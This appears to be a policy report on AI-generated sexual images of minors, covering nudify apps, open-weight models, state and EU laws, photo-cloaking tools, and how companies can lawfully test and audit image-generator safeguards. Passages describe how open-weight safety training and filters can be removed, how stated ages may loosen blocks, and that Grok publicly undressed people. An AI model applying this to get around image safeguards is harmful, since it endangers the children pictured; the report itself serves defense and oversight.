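A juvenile court can order counseling, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a boy should have to face a felony charge before he gets it. Court supervision seems justified for someone who made hundreds of pictures, threatened a girl or continued after a warning. If a boy made one picture, showed nobody and cooperates, a state could offer counseling first and keep the option of charging him if he refuses. In either case, support for the girl shouldn't depend on whether prosecutors charge him.

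### Should a refused request be a crime?

OpenAI proposes that states make clear that people can face prosecution for deliberately trying to create CSAM with a prompt, even when a safeguard stops them. It argues that this would allow earlier intervention, particularly against offenders who test safeguards repeatedly. OpenAI cites a count by the campaign Enough Abuse, according to which 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. The proposal would ensure that these laws also cover failed attempts.

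A 14-year-old might ask once for a nude of a classmate, get a refusal and stop. If he meant the request, OpenAI's proposal would clearly make him guilty of an attempt, and believing that fakes are legal would usually be no defense. The proposal makes no separate provision for offenders under 18.

The proposal wouldn't directly change whether a company has to report him, because the federal duty to report depends on federal offenses. It would change what local police and prosecutors can do with a report. If the request itself is a crime, officers could more easily justify a search, and they might find fakes he made elsewhere. For the girls in those pictures, this is the best argument for including minors in the proposal.

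But the same law would give police grounds to seize the phone of a boy who had typed one stupid sentence and never had a picture. It would also be hard to prove who typed the request and why. A friend might have typed it on his phone, or a worried girl might have entered her own name to find out whether someone could make a fake of her.

States could make these attempts clearly punishable for adults and send a minor to counseling or an education program after a first refused request. Prosecutors could still bring a juvenile case if the minor kept trying after a warning, threatened someone or had already made such images. Police would have weaker grounds for a search after a single request, so they would sometimes miss an existing collection. But this approach would avoid starting a felony case against a 14-year-old who may have stopped after the first refusal.

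## Nudify apps and open-weight models, where the developer cannot refuse

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer doesn't see the requests, so it cannot refuse them, suspend an account or give the police a record.

### What the developer gives up

A developer can ship an open-weight model with the same kinds of checks as a hosted generator, but those checks are ordinary software running on the user's machine, so the user can remove them. The developer can also train the model to avoid producing sexual images. That training changes the weights, the numbers that determine what the model draws, but anyone who has the weights can change them again and share the altered model with people who couldn't have altered it themselves.

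The developer of an open-weight model also cannot fix a mistake for everyone after release. It can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it. By contrast, OpenAI can correct a weakness in its hosted generator for all users at once.

Open-weight models already produce much of this material. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, the Stable Diffusion family made a little over 42% of the AI sexual images, and another open-weight family made about two thirds of the videos. These shares are estimates from software that predicts which model produced a picture.

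### Who runs the model

A teenager with a powerful enough computer could run one of these models at home, but is much more likely to use an app or website that someone else built, as did most of the young people in Thorn's survey who had made such images. The operator sets up the model and rents the servers, so the teenager only has to upload a photo.

The operator of a nudify app could block that photo but doesn't, because he earns money from the result. The developer of the underlying model can't make him block it and may not know he exists.

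Outsiders usually can't tell which model a nudify app uses. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) found no study of the link between particular models and nudify apps. Operators say their apps use generative AI but don't name the model.

At least one such app used a hosted model. *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 investigation by the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes an iPhone app that undressed a woman in a test photo after displaying a notice that xAI might process the image. The app's developer said he hadn't known that Grok could produce "such extreme content" and had since tightened the moderation settings. xAI could have blocked that request in every app that used Grok, so strict safeguards on hosted models can stop some nudify apps as well.

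A teenager can also ask a stranger to make the picture. On the 4chan board, requests for images of people who weren't famous outnumbered requests for celebrities almost three to one, and one person produced 780 items. Those counts don't show how many requests came from minors.

### Choices before release

The developer of an open-weight model can start by removing CSAM from the training data, but a model that has learned about children and nudity from separate pictures can still combine the two. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

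Removing sexual images from a model's training data should do more to prevent fake nudes of classmates than removing images of children, because the uploaded photo already shows the child. But sexual content is hard to remove completely. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a classifier to filter out training images that were likely to be sexual, and researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit images.

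The developer should also test versions of the model that its staff have retrained, because some users will retrain it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* proposes that undoing the protection should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. In the study's experiments, undoing it took less than an hour.

An open-weight model's license can forbid using it to make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The license gives the developer a legal claim against an identifiable company that breaks it and gives model-sharing sites a reason to delete altered versions of the model, but it won't stop a 15-year-old or an anonymous operator.

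If none of this is enough, the developer can withhold the weights and offer the model only as a hosted service. That keeps every check in place but doesn't affect models people have already downloaded.

### A test of removing children from the training data

In the concept-filtering study, the researchers removed children rather than sexual content because "child" is easier to define.

They first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in training data. The most sensitive method used both the picture and its caption. In a labeled set of about 10,000 pictures, it found 93.9% of those with children but also flagged 35% of those without. If 7% of two billion training pictures showed children, this method would miss about 8.5 million of them.

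The researchers then trained image models from scratch, with and without the filter, on collections of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures. They couldn't legally or ethically try to make CSAM, so they tried to make pictures of a child wearing glasses instead. Like nudity, glasses can affect whether a viewer recognizes someone as a child. Human raters judged whether each attempt had worked.

Filtering made the task harder, but 12 prompts still gave a 95% chance of at least one success, which means between 22% and 24% of single prompts worked. With the larger collection, nine prompts were enough. The researchers expect filtering to be even less effective in commercial models, which learn from billions of pictures.

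The filtered models also drew older children. Raters put the average age at about 15, compared with about seven and a half for the unfiltered models. The shift might protect young children a little, but 15 is a typical age for a high school student's classmates.

After more training on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more prompt than the unfiltered ones. The researchers also trained the models to generate pictures of three child actors who became famous too late to be in the original training data. This experiment comes closest to the case of a classmate, and the filter did not significantly affect whether raters recognized the children. Only five people rated those pictures, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

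Even a filter that removed every child from the training data would not have been enough. To simulate one, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model had been trained. No prompt made the model produce the character, but after further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. The researchers conclude that filtering out children gives "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

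The filter also had side effects. One filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures contained children and had been removed from its training data.

The researchers used glasses as an imperfect substitute for nudity, and they tested an older model design. They also studied images made mainly from text. Removing children from the training data should help even less against someone who uploads a girl's photo.

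### The companies a nudify app depends on

A nudify operator who ignores the developer's license still needs other businesses. Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to map 11 kinds of technology behind fake intimate images. People make the images with training data, models and apps, and spread them through websites and messaging services. They find the tools through online communities, search engines, advertising and app stores. Model-sharing sites, cloud companies and payment firms keep the business running.

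Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit of 85 nudify websites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Indicator estimated that the business was worth more than $36 million.

| Part of the supply chain | What someone tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Online communities | Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018 | Many members moved to a site called MrDeepFakes |
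| Model-sharing sites | Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 | Users copied more than 5,000 models to another site, Hugging Face |
| Infrastructure companies | A service provider cut off MrDeepFakes in May 2025 | The site lost its data and closed, with over 650,000 users |
| App stores | Apple and Google removed dozens of apps in January 2026 | Investigators found more in April |

Civitai's users could move the models because they had copies. The 5,000 uploads show that the files survived, but not that as many people kept using them. 404 Media called Civitai's ban a major blow to people who make sexual fakes. MrDeepFakes was more vulnerable because it depended on data and services that its owners couldn't replace. Most nudify apps are probably vulnerable in the same way, since they need servers, customers and a way to collect money.

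In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to keep nudify tools out of their search results. They also asked card companies and payment services such as PayPal and Apple Pay to drop the sellers. Ding and colleagues report no measured effect from either request. They recommend studying how each intervention affects the rest of the supply chain, which would show whether users gave up or moved elsewhere.

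### Nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores

Apple and Google review apps before offering them in their stores, and both have rules against sexual content. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, still identified 64 apps that could undress women in images or put them in minimal clothing. Google's store had 55 of them and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both. Investigators tested most of the apps with AI-generated photos of women, and in some cases relied on the sexual templates that an app advertised.

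People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million. Many are general photo or face-swapping tools, so most of those downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity, but this also means a reviewer can't identify such an app from its name. Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make fake nudes and another 16 refused only some attempts.

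After the January report, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. In April, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores with new accounts and tested the top ten apps for each of seven search terms. About 40% of the apps in each store could digitally undress women (18 of 46 in Apple's and 20 of 49 in Google's). The stores also showed ads for such apps, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more.

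Two apps from the January report no longer made nudes in April, but they still put women in bikinis. Grok's own app, which often came up first, refused the investigators' requests.

In the April investigation, 31 nudify apps had age ratings that made them available to minors. One app, rated for all ages, put a clothed woman's face on a topless body without any warning. Google said an outside organization sets the ratings in its store. Texas now requires a parent to approve each download, but a parent who sees a harmless-looking face-swapping app rated for all ages might say yes.

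An 18+ rating would help with that, but it wouldn't protect a girl from an older user or from a boy with an adult's phone. To protect her from them, the store would have to remove the app or make its developer block sexual edits. In May 2026, the digital privacy group EPIC joined a coalition of 55 organizations that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over these apps (EPIC, 2026).

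### Can families protect a photo before posting it?

Several research groups have tried to protect the photo instead. Their software adds changes too faint for people to notice, meant to confuse an AI model that later tries to edit the picture. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these methods against nudification.

The researchers used 648 AI-generated pictures of clothed adults, half of them women, from 27 nationalities and in four settings. After protecting each picture, they had an open-weight model try to undress the person. Software then scored the result from 0 to 1, where 1 means it found no nudity or exposed skin. Each method has to assume which part of the picture someone will edit, so they also tested what happened when that assumption was slightly wrong.

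| Protection | Score when the assumption was exactly right | Score when it was slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Even in the easiest test, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection. DiffVax did better but left visible noise on the picture. AdvPaint worked well only when its assumption was exactly right, which nobody posting a photo can guarantee. It still helped when the assumption was slightly wrong, but its score fell to 0.28 as the mismatch grew. Ordinary editing software produces such mismatches by itself, and Qiwei and colleagues did not use a special attack.

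Three of the methods made the face much harder for recognition software to match with the original, but a girl's classmates might still recognize her hair or her bedroom.

These methods probably seemed more effective in this test than they really are. Qiwei and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older model that the methods' developers had in mind, and did not try to clean the pictures before editing them. The methods may do worse against a newer app.

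A family or school therefore shouldn't treat a "protected" photo as safe to post. Limiting who can see it is more useful, at least against strangers. Some schools in Australia and South Korea let students keep their pictures out of the yearbook, according to Ding and colleagues. This can help a worried student, but she gives up her place in the yearbook because of what another student might do.

### Laws against the tools

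Most US state laws on this subject punish people who make or share the pictures. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states, all of which apply to victims of any age, and found that only five explicitly covered technology companies. Of those five, the laws in California and New York concern websites where people post images, while those in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas concern the tools that make them.

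Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make the illegal material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider of a tool that someone has used to make it, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. A nudify app that nobody has used yet might therefore be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. A general-purpose generator with weak filters could fall outside Tennessee's law but expose its provider to a lawsuit in Arkansas once someone has used it to make the material.

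Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture or doing it for them. A prosecutor can act before anyone shares the fake. Ding and colleagues think the law covers apps but not the models behind them.

American officials have also used older laws. San Francisco's city attorney announced in June 2025 that his office had shut down ten nudify websites. The FTC's letters to 12 nudify services in 2026 concerned only the duty to remove pictures, not the business of making them.

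The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced earlier that year, also proposed making it a crime to possess or supply an AI model made or adapted to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. That crime could cover an altered open-weight model on a private computer, which a ban on apps might miss. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of a nudify site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. An age check may keep a 14-year-old from using such a site, but it doesn't stop an adult from uploading a photo of a 14-year-old.

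The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that make CSAM or realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexual activity without the person's explicit consent. A fake picture of a classmate in a swimsuit probably falls outside this wording. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

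Companies can still sell image generators with adequate safeguards against such material, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The European Commission's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse and detecting abuse. An open-weight developer probably can't rely on either, because users can undo the training and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them.

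Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) summarizes an early audit reported by WIRED. Two researchers could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudify sites from at least two EU countries. Eight of the ten sites removed clothing from an AI-generated picture of a woman, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard was a box where users confirmed they had consent. WIRED published its report within two days of the ban taking effect, so it's too early to say that enforcement has failed.

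### Open or closed weights?

Open weights have benefits. The concept-filtering study and BODYBENCH both used open-weight models, and a company that controlled access could have refused or restricted such research. People can also edit family photos without sending them to a company, and small firms can build products without depending on a larger one. Hosting does not guarantee safety either, since Grok was a hosted model when it publicly generated images that undressed people.

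Supporters of restriction argue that a release can't be undone and that its victims had no say in it. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 altered models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them sexual. A company hosting a model with this problem could fix it, report users or shut the model down.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm one more open model adds. Its developer can argue that anyone who wants a fake nude already has the tools. This argument is fairly convincing if the model edits people no better than existing ones, but much weaker if it produces more realistic bodies or runs easily on a phone. A teenager who could run the model on his phone wouldn't need an app operator's servers, so cloud companies and payment firms could no longer stop him.

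A developer could reasonably keep the weights of a strong photo-editing model private and release models that are less useful for this abuse. If it releases an editing model, it should remove as much sexual content from the training data as it can and publish test results for retrained versions.

### What hosted safeguards achieve if users can switch

As an invented example, suppose 100 students want to make a fake nude, and 40 try a hosted generator first while 60 go straight to a nudify app. If the generator blocks all 40 and half of them switch to an app that works, the generator's safeguards prevent 20 fakes.

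Now suppose the generator blocks nobody, but app stores and search engines make nudify apps so hard to find that half the students looking for one give up. That prevents at most 30 fakes, and fewer if some of those students turn to the generator. With both measures, 20 students stop after the refusal and the other 20 join the 60 who are looking for an app. Half of those 80 give up, so the two measures together prevent 60 fakes, more than the sum of what each prevents alone.

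The benefit of refusing depends on how many students then switch to another tool, and none of the surveys of young people measured that. Researchers could ask those who have made fakes which tool they tried first and what they did if it refused.

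## Testing and auditing safeguards without making illegal images

The most direct test of whether an image generator will undress a 15-year-old is to upload a photo of one and ask. In the United States, a safety tester who does this and succeeds has made CSAM, which is a crime whatever the reason. Even a test in which the safeguard works can produce an illegal image, because testing the check on finished images requires the model to make one for it to block. If the photo shows a real girl, the tester also does to her what the safeguard is supposed to prevent.

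### Who may test what

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what US law allows each kind of organization to do. Developers can use hashes of known CSAM but, with narrow exceptions, can't hold the material or train on it. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold it and help others build detection software, but they can't try to generate it. Law enforcement agencies can try to generate it, but they may lack the money or technical skill. The companies that understand the generators best therefore can't run the most direct test, which is to try to generate CSAM.

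Some developers report testing their safeguards with harmless substitutes for illegal images, while others don't discuss the subject. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card, which describes a model and its tests, but only the cards for the two versions of OpenAI's discontinued Sora discussed CSAM. The other companies may have good safeguards, but outsiders can't tell from their documentation.

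Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbor" that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their models for CSAM. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes this proposal and two weaker options, either of which a later administration could withdraw. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute testers, much as it decided in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. The president could also issue an executive order.

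One objection to exempting testers from prosecution is that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only a company's employees and contractors. This would make the exemption harder to abuse, but each company would choose who examines it, and independent researchers whom no company had hired would still risk prosecution. Some people in Congress object for a different reason: they see safer testing as a favor to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

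*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, November 2026) still found no US exemption that lets approved organizations test whether an AI system can produce CSAM. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but a tester there could face federal charges.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill from July 2025, would encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM in their training data, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Companies that followed its guidelines in good faith would get legal protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. The bill addresses a different problem from safeguard testing, because cleaning the training data would not show a company what its finished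 generator does with a classmate's photo.

Britain has passed a law on testing but has not yet put it into practice. The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to the government's factsheets on the *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*. Section 111 allows the government to authorize organizations to test whether AI systems can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), the minister responsible, also included non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography in the testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of an organization that possesses a CSAM generator to learn what it can do.

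The UK government's memorandum to Parliament leaves open the possibility of fining authorized testers who break their safety conditions. But Mai and colleagues report that the authorization scheme is not yet operating. It also won't change American law, so a US company using it would have to keep the tests, the images and probably the testers in Britain.

British companies have another reason to keep records of their tests. Since June 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to stop people from making such images of anyone who hadn't consented, and dated test results would help show this.

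### Lawful substitutes

A company can test its safeguards by disconnecting the image model and sending requests only through the checks that come before it. No picture can result, but the tester can still see whether the system refuses, what it tells the user and whether it flags the account. If the test needs an upload, an AI-generated portrait of a clothed teenager avoids involving a real child. Lawyers should approve the setup first, because US law doesn't settle when a request alone becomes a criminal attempt. A tester who disconnected the image model has a good argument that they never intended to make an illegal picture.

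This test measures how often the early checks miss a request. A missed request would not always give a student the picture, because the model might produce something harmless or the last check might block the result. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, for example, the image check caught most of the prohibited pictures that the prompt check missed.

Testing each classifier separately helps a company find the weak one. It can test its age classifier on ordinary photos of teenagers whose families have agreed, and its nudity classifier on pictures of adults. But neither set includes nude images of minors, which the safeguards most need to catch. A fake nude may join a 15-year-old's face to an adult-looking body, which could lead the age classifier to overestimate her age. A classifier that recognizes 97% of clothed teenagers might do much worse on such images, and the company can't lawfully make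 them to test it.

The company can send its detector to a hotline for part of that test. Hotline staff run it on real CSAM and return only the error rates, so the company never handles the pictures and can't train its detector to pass that particular test. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team similarly depends on authorized partners and that waiting for their feedback slows its work. Companies that use a ready-made detector, such as the one announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* in November 2026, also need results from someone legally allowed to hold the material.

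A hotline's collection may consist mostly of photographs of abuse. A detector could score well on those and still miss a fake made from a yearbook portrait, so the hotline should report the results for such fakes separately. The hotline still can't test the generator itself.

A company can test the whole system, with the image model running, on photos of adults. Volunteers can agree in writing to sexual edits of their photos, with rules on who sees the results and when the company deletes them. AI-generated portraits of adults avoid the need for consent, but some systems may treat them differently from photographs. A generator should refuse to undress any real person without consent, so a failure on a 40-year-old volunteer's photo is a serious warning that it may fail on a classmate's photo too.

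Passing a test on adult volunteers is weaker evidence of how a generator will handle pictures of classmates. A company may allow adults to put themselves in swimwear but forbid the same edit for children, and a test on adults can't show whether the generator enforces the rule for children. A 19-year-old volunteer looks more like a high school student than a 40-year-old does, but a nude picture of her might look like a picture of a child and create the legal problem that the test was meant to avoid. The company should use volunteers who are clearly adults and accept a less realistic test.

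Mai and colleagues consider it an open question when results from such substitutes apply to real abuse material. An experiment by Kale and colleagues illustrates one difficulty. They trained image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and people with eyeglasses, but never blonde people with eyeglasses, and tested whether the models could combine the two.

When the training data included 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the results showed the combination. With 1,000 pictures, 1.5% did. In a related experiment with black hair, the researchers steered the model more deliberately and got the combination over 25% of the time, with only 250 pictures of glasses in the training data. A tester who had made only ordinary attempts could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't combine the two, when it occasionally did so by chance. Similarly, a low failure rate in a lawful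 test applies only to users who try about as hard as the testers did.

Researchers can also inspect some open-weight models without generating images. People often specialize these models with adapters, small add-on files that change what the model draws. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) addresses how to tell from a model's internals whether someone has specialized it for CSAM. According to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, researchers using the method feed random data into the adapted model, record how the adapter changes the computation at several points, and stop before the model produces an image. They then average these measurements and compare them with those from adapters whose purpose they already know.

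The method identified adapters made for CSAM with 100% accuracy in tests on three types of models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) presents an approach that needs even less computation because it reads the adapter file without running the model. Both could help a model-sharing site screen uploads. Neither shows whether a general-purpose photo editor would undress a classmate, because a model can do that even if no one has adapted it to make CSAM.

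### A test plan

Testers can find the cause of a failure by changing only one detail of a request at a time. For example, if the generator blocks a sexual edit when the user gives no age but allows it when the user claims to be 15, the testers know that the claim caused the failure.

| What to vary | Versions to test | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | None, 14, 17, adult | Blocks the same sexual edits at every age |
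| Other age signals | None, weak, strong | Passes them to a reviewer and doesn't let them loosen a block |
| Peer signals | None, school setting, named classmate, several classmates | Still allows ordinary edits and takes sexual ones more seriously |
| Type of image | Ordinary edit, swimwear or suggestive pose, nude | Allows the first and blocks the other two if the person may be under 18 |
| Number of attempts | 1, 3, 20 | Responds more firmly as blocked attempts accumulate |

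These versions give 432 combinations, so testing ten photos for each would require 4,320 sessions. A company could test the most common and most dangerous combinations more heavily. Sexual requests about apparent minors should run only with the image model disconnected, though tests with adults can use the full system. Sessions with repeated attempts must keep the usual account limits on, or the company won't learn whether a pause stops the user in time.

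To measure missed requests, testers should count the sessions in which a user gets at least one prohibited picture. When the image model is disconnected, they can count only the requests that pass every check before image generation, and they should report that number separately. To measure wrongful blocks, they should request harmless edits to the same photos, such as removing a passerby from a class picture.

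Before a test of escalation, people with experience in child protection and the law should write down the mildest and harshest acceptable responses to each scenario. Testers can then count responses that are too weak separately from those that are too harsh. A single average could make a system look adequate even if it ignores boys who keep trying to make these images and bans girls who ask for help because someone has made a fake of them. Any reports the test triggers have to stay inside the company so that NCMEC and the police don't spend time looking for an invented child.

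Adults who work with teenagers can grade the generator's replies, but the company should also ask some teenagers to read them. The teenagers need to see only the text. A reply has failed if a 14-year-old can't explain afterwards why the generator refused and where to get help.

The company should break down all these errors by the sex and skin tone of the person pictured and by the language of the request. Native speakers should write the requests, since translated ones may lack the slang that teenagers use. These comparisons require large samples. If the generator wrongly blocks 2% of harmless edits for one group and 4% for another, testers would need about 1,140 harmless edits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

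Automated graders make large tests affordable, but their mistakes matter a lot when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly marks 0.5% of acceptable pictures as unsafe would give a perfect system a failure rate of about 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels for Images 2.5 may contain errors. Human reviewers should check every apparent failure and a random sample of the passes, which they can lawfully do when the pictures show adults.

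This work can still distress the people who do it. Kale and colleagues cite evidence of trauma among moderators and police officers who see abuse material. Blurred previews and automated testing can reduce exposure, but human testers are still needed because offenders keep finding new approaches.

The testers should give the company the requests that got past the safeguards and publish only the failure rates. Computer security researchers usually warn the maker privately and publish after a fix, but Mai and colleagues note that this depends on the maker wanting to fix the problem. The owner of a general-purpose generator may want to, but a nudify operator would use the same warning to avoid detection.

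### How many tests are enough

OpenAI's Images 2.5 test found a 0.52% failure rate for sexual prompts. The test's percentages suggest that this was one unsafe picture in 193 prompts. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.9%, or from about one failure in 10,000 prompts to one in 35.

Two failures in 386 prompts would also round to 0.52%, with an interval of about 0.06% to 1.9%. Readers don't have to guess the counts when a company publishes them along with the percentages.

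Even when a safeguard passes every test, its true failure rate is uncertain. If that rate is 0.1%, each test has a 99.9% chance of passing, and the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is 0.999^*n*, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 tests. A company that has seen no failures therefore needs about 3,000 tests before it can say, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, so after 300 tests without a failure, the company can claim only that the rate is below 1%.

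| Failures seen | Tests needed to show a rate below 1% | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The company has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding tests after each failure until the numbers look good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests by trying 100 small variations on each of 30 photos. If the system handles one version of a photo correctly, it will probably handle similar versions correctly too. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1 between tests on the same photo, the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones. With no failures, the company could claim only that its failure rate is below about 1.1%, which is eleven times its target.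 Adding more photos would help much more than adding more variations.

Splitting the results into groups creates a similar problem. If 3,000 tests are divided equally among 12 combinations of sex, skin tone and language, each group gets 250 tests. Even with no failures, 250 tests can show only that a group's failure rate is below about 1.2%. A company that promises a failure rate below 0.1% for every group would need about 3,000 tests per group, or 36,000 in total.

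These numbers apply only to the kinds of requests in the test set. If testers wrote all 3,000 requests in formal English, a filter that blocks every one may still miss a boy's request in slang or Spanish. The company should keep part of the set secret from the engineers who build the filters, and add new requests as it learns how users behave.

### Incidents that a model test misses

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. The incidents came from three public databases, and the researchers sorted them by type of harm and the main failure behind it. A third (447) involved sexualization or sexual exploitation.

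Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team classified the incidents independently, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm, 0.67 for the main failure and 0.58 for whether the outcome might have been worse than the reports confirmed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

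Researchers classed 779 of the main failures as problems with how people or organizations deployed and used AI, and 196 as technical failures of the model. Each incident could have only one main failure, so these counts don't show that filters matter less than policies. When students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a nudify app on photos of their classmates in 2023, the researchers recorded "malicious use" as the main failure and listed the tool's lack of restrictions as a contributing cause, which they didn't count. A filter that refused the photos would have prevented the incident.

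The databases also rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, and no incident record includes a child's own account. The counts therefore can't show how common each harm is.

In the Spanish case, the girls in the pictures had never used the app, so Jiao and colleagues argue that controls on the user can't protect them. That is clearly true of controls on the girls' own accounts. A parent could have blocked every image generator on a daughter's phone without affecting what a boy did on his. Controls on the boy, such as pausing his access, could have helped, but they would fail if he borrowed an older brother's account. The generator has to protect the person in the picture whoever is asking, so a test plan should include pictured people who have no account.

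### What an outside auditor should inspect

Even if a generator does well in a laboratory test, a girl can be left without help if nobody reads her complaint. Kale and colleagues consider outside assessment of a whole system an open problem, partly because companies have little incentive to give outsiders access. An outside auditor needs access to the company's records as well as the model, and should have the right to publish findings the company dislikes.

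Logs of blocked requests show what the filters caught, but the auditor also has to look for what they missed. Random sampling is a poor way to find these misses. In the earlier invented example, users made a million edits to photos of children in a month, and the checks missed 4 of 200 abusive attempts. A random sample of 10,000 allowed edits would have only about a 4% chance of including any of those four. The auditor should instead concentrate on allowed edits from accounts with earlier blocked requests, and on those that a second classifier flags as suspicious.

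The auditor should work from text and decision records where possible, because opening the images could mean viewing or copying CSAM. If staff find CSAM during the audit, the company must report it as it would at any other time.

The auditor should examine the slowest reviews as well as the average review time, and check whether reviewers dealt with urgent cases first. Suppose reviewers handle 95 of 100 flagged cases within an hour, and the other five wait from Friday evening until Monday morning. The median is under an hour, but a boy in one of those five cases has had a whole weekend to send a picture around.

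The auditor should look for cases that the company should have reported to the authorities but didn't, and for reports that lacked the details police need. NCMEC can tell the company which reports it couldn't send to a local police force.

A low number of appeals may mean that the company makes few mistakes, or that users can't find the appeal form. A 14-year-old may also be too ashamed to appeal. The auditor should therefore review a sample of bans that nobody appealed and compare the share that were wrong with the share of appealed bans that the company reverses. Errors may be more common for some groups of users, as they are in age estimation.

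To find repeat offenders, the auditor should count people rather than accounts, as far as the records allow. If a company bans 1,000 accounts and 300 of their owners return within a week, the number of bans is a poor measure of how well it protects people. The auditor should also check how many users tried again after a pause, and whether any of them managed to generate an image.

Victims' complaints may reveal failures that the company's checks missed. The auditor should submit test complaints without an account to see whether a depicted girl could reach a person and how long an answer would take. Real complaints can also help the company trace an image back to the original request. OpenAI attaches origin information to the images its generator makes and embeds an invisible watermark, which is meant to be harder to lose.

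A girl shouldn't have to send the company an illegal picture of herself to prove where it came from. NCMEC or the police, who may lawfully hold the picture, could check it for the generator's watermark and tell the company if they find one. The company could then find the request in its logs and work out which check should have stopped it. A picture without the watermark may still have come from that generator, because someone may have removed the mark.
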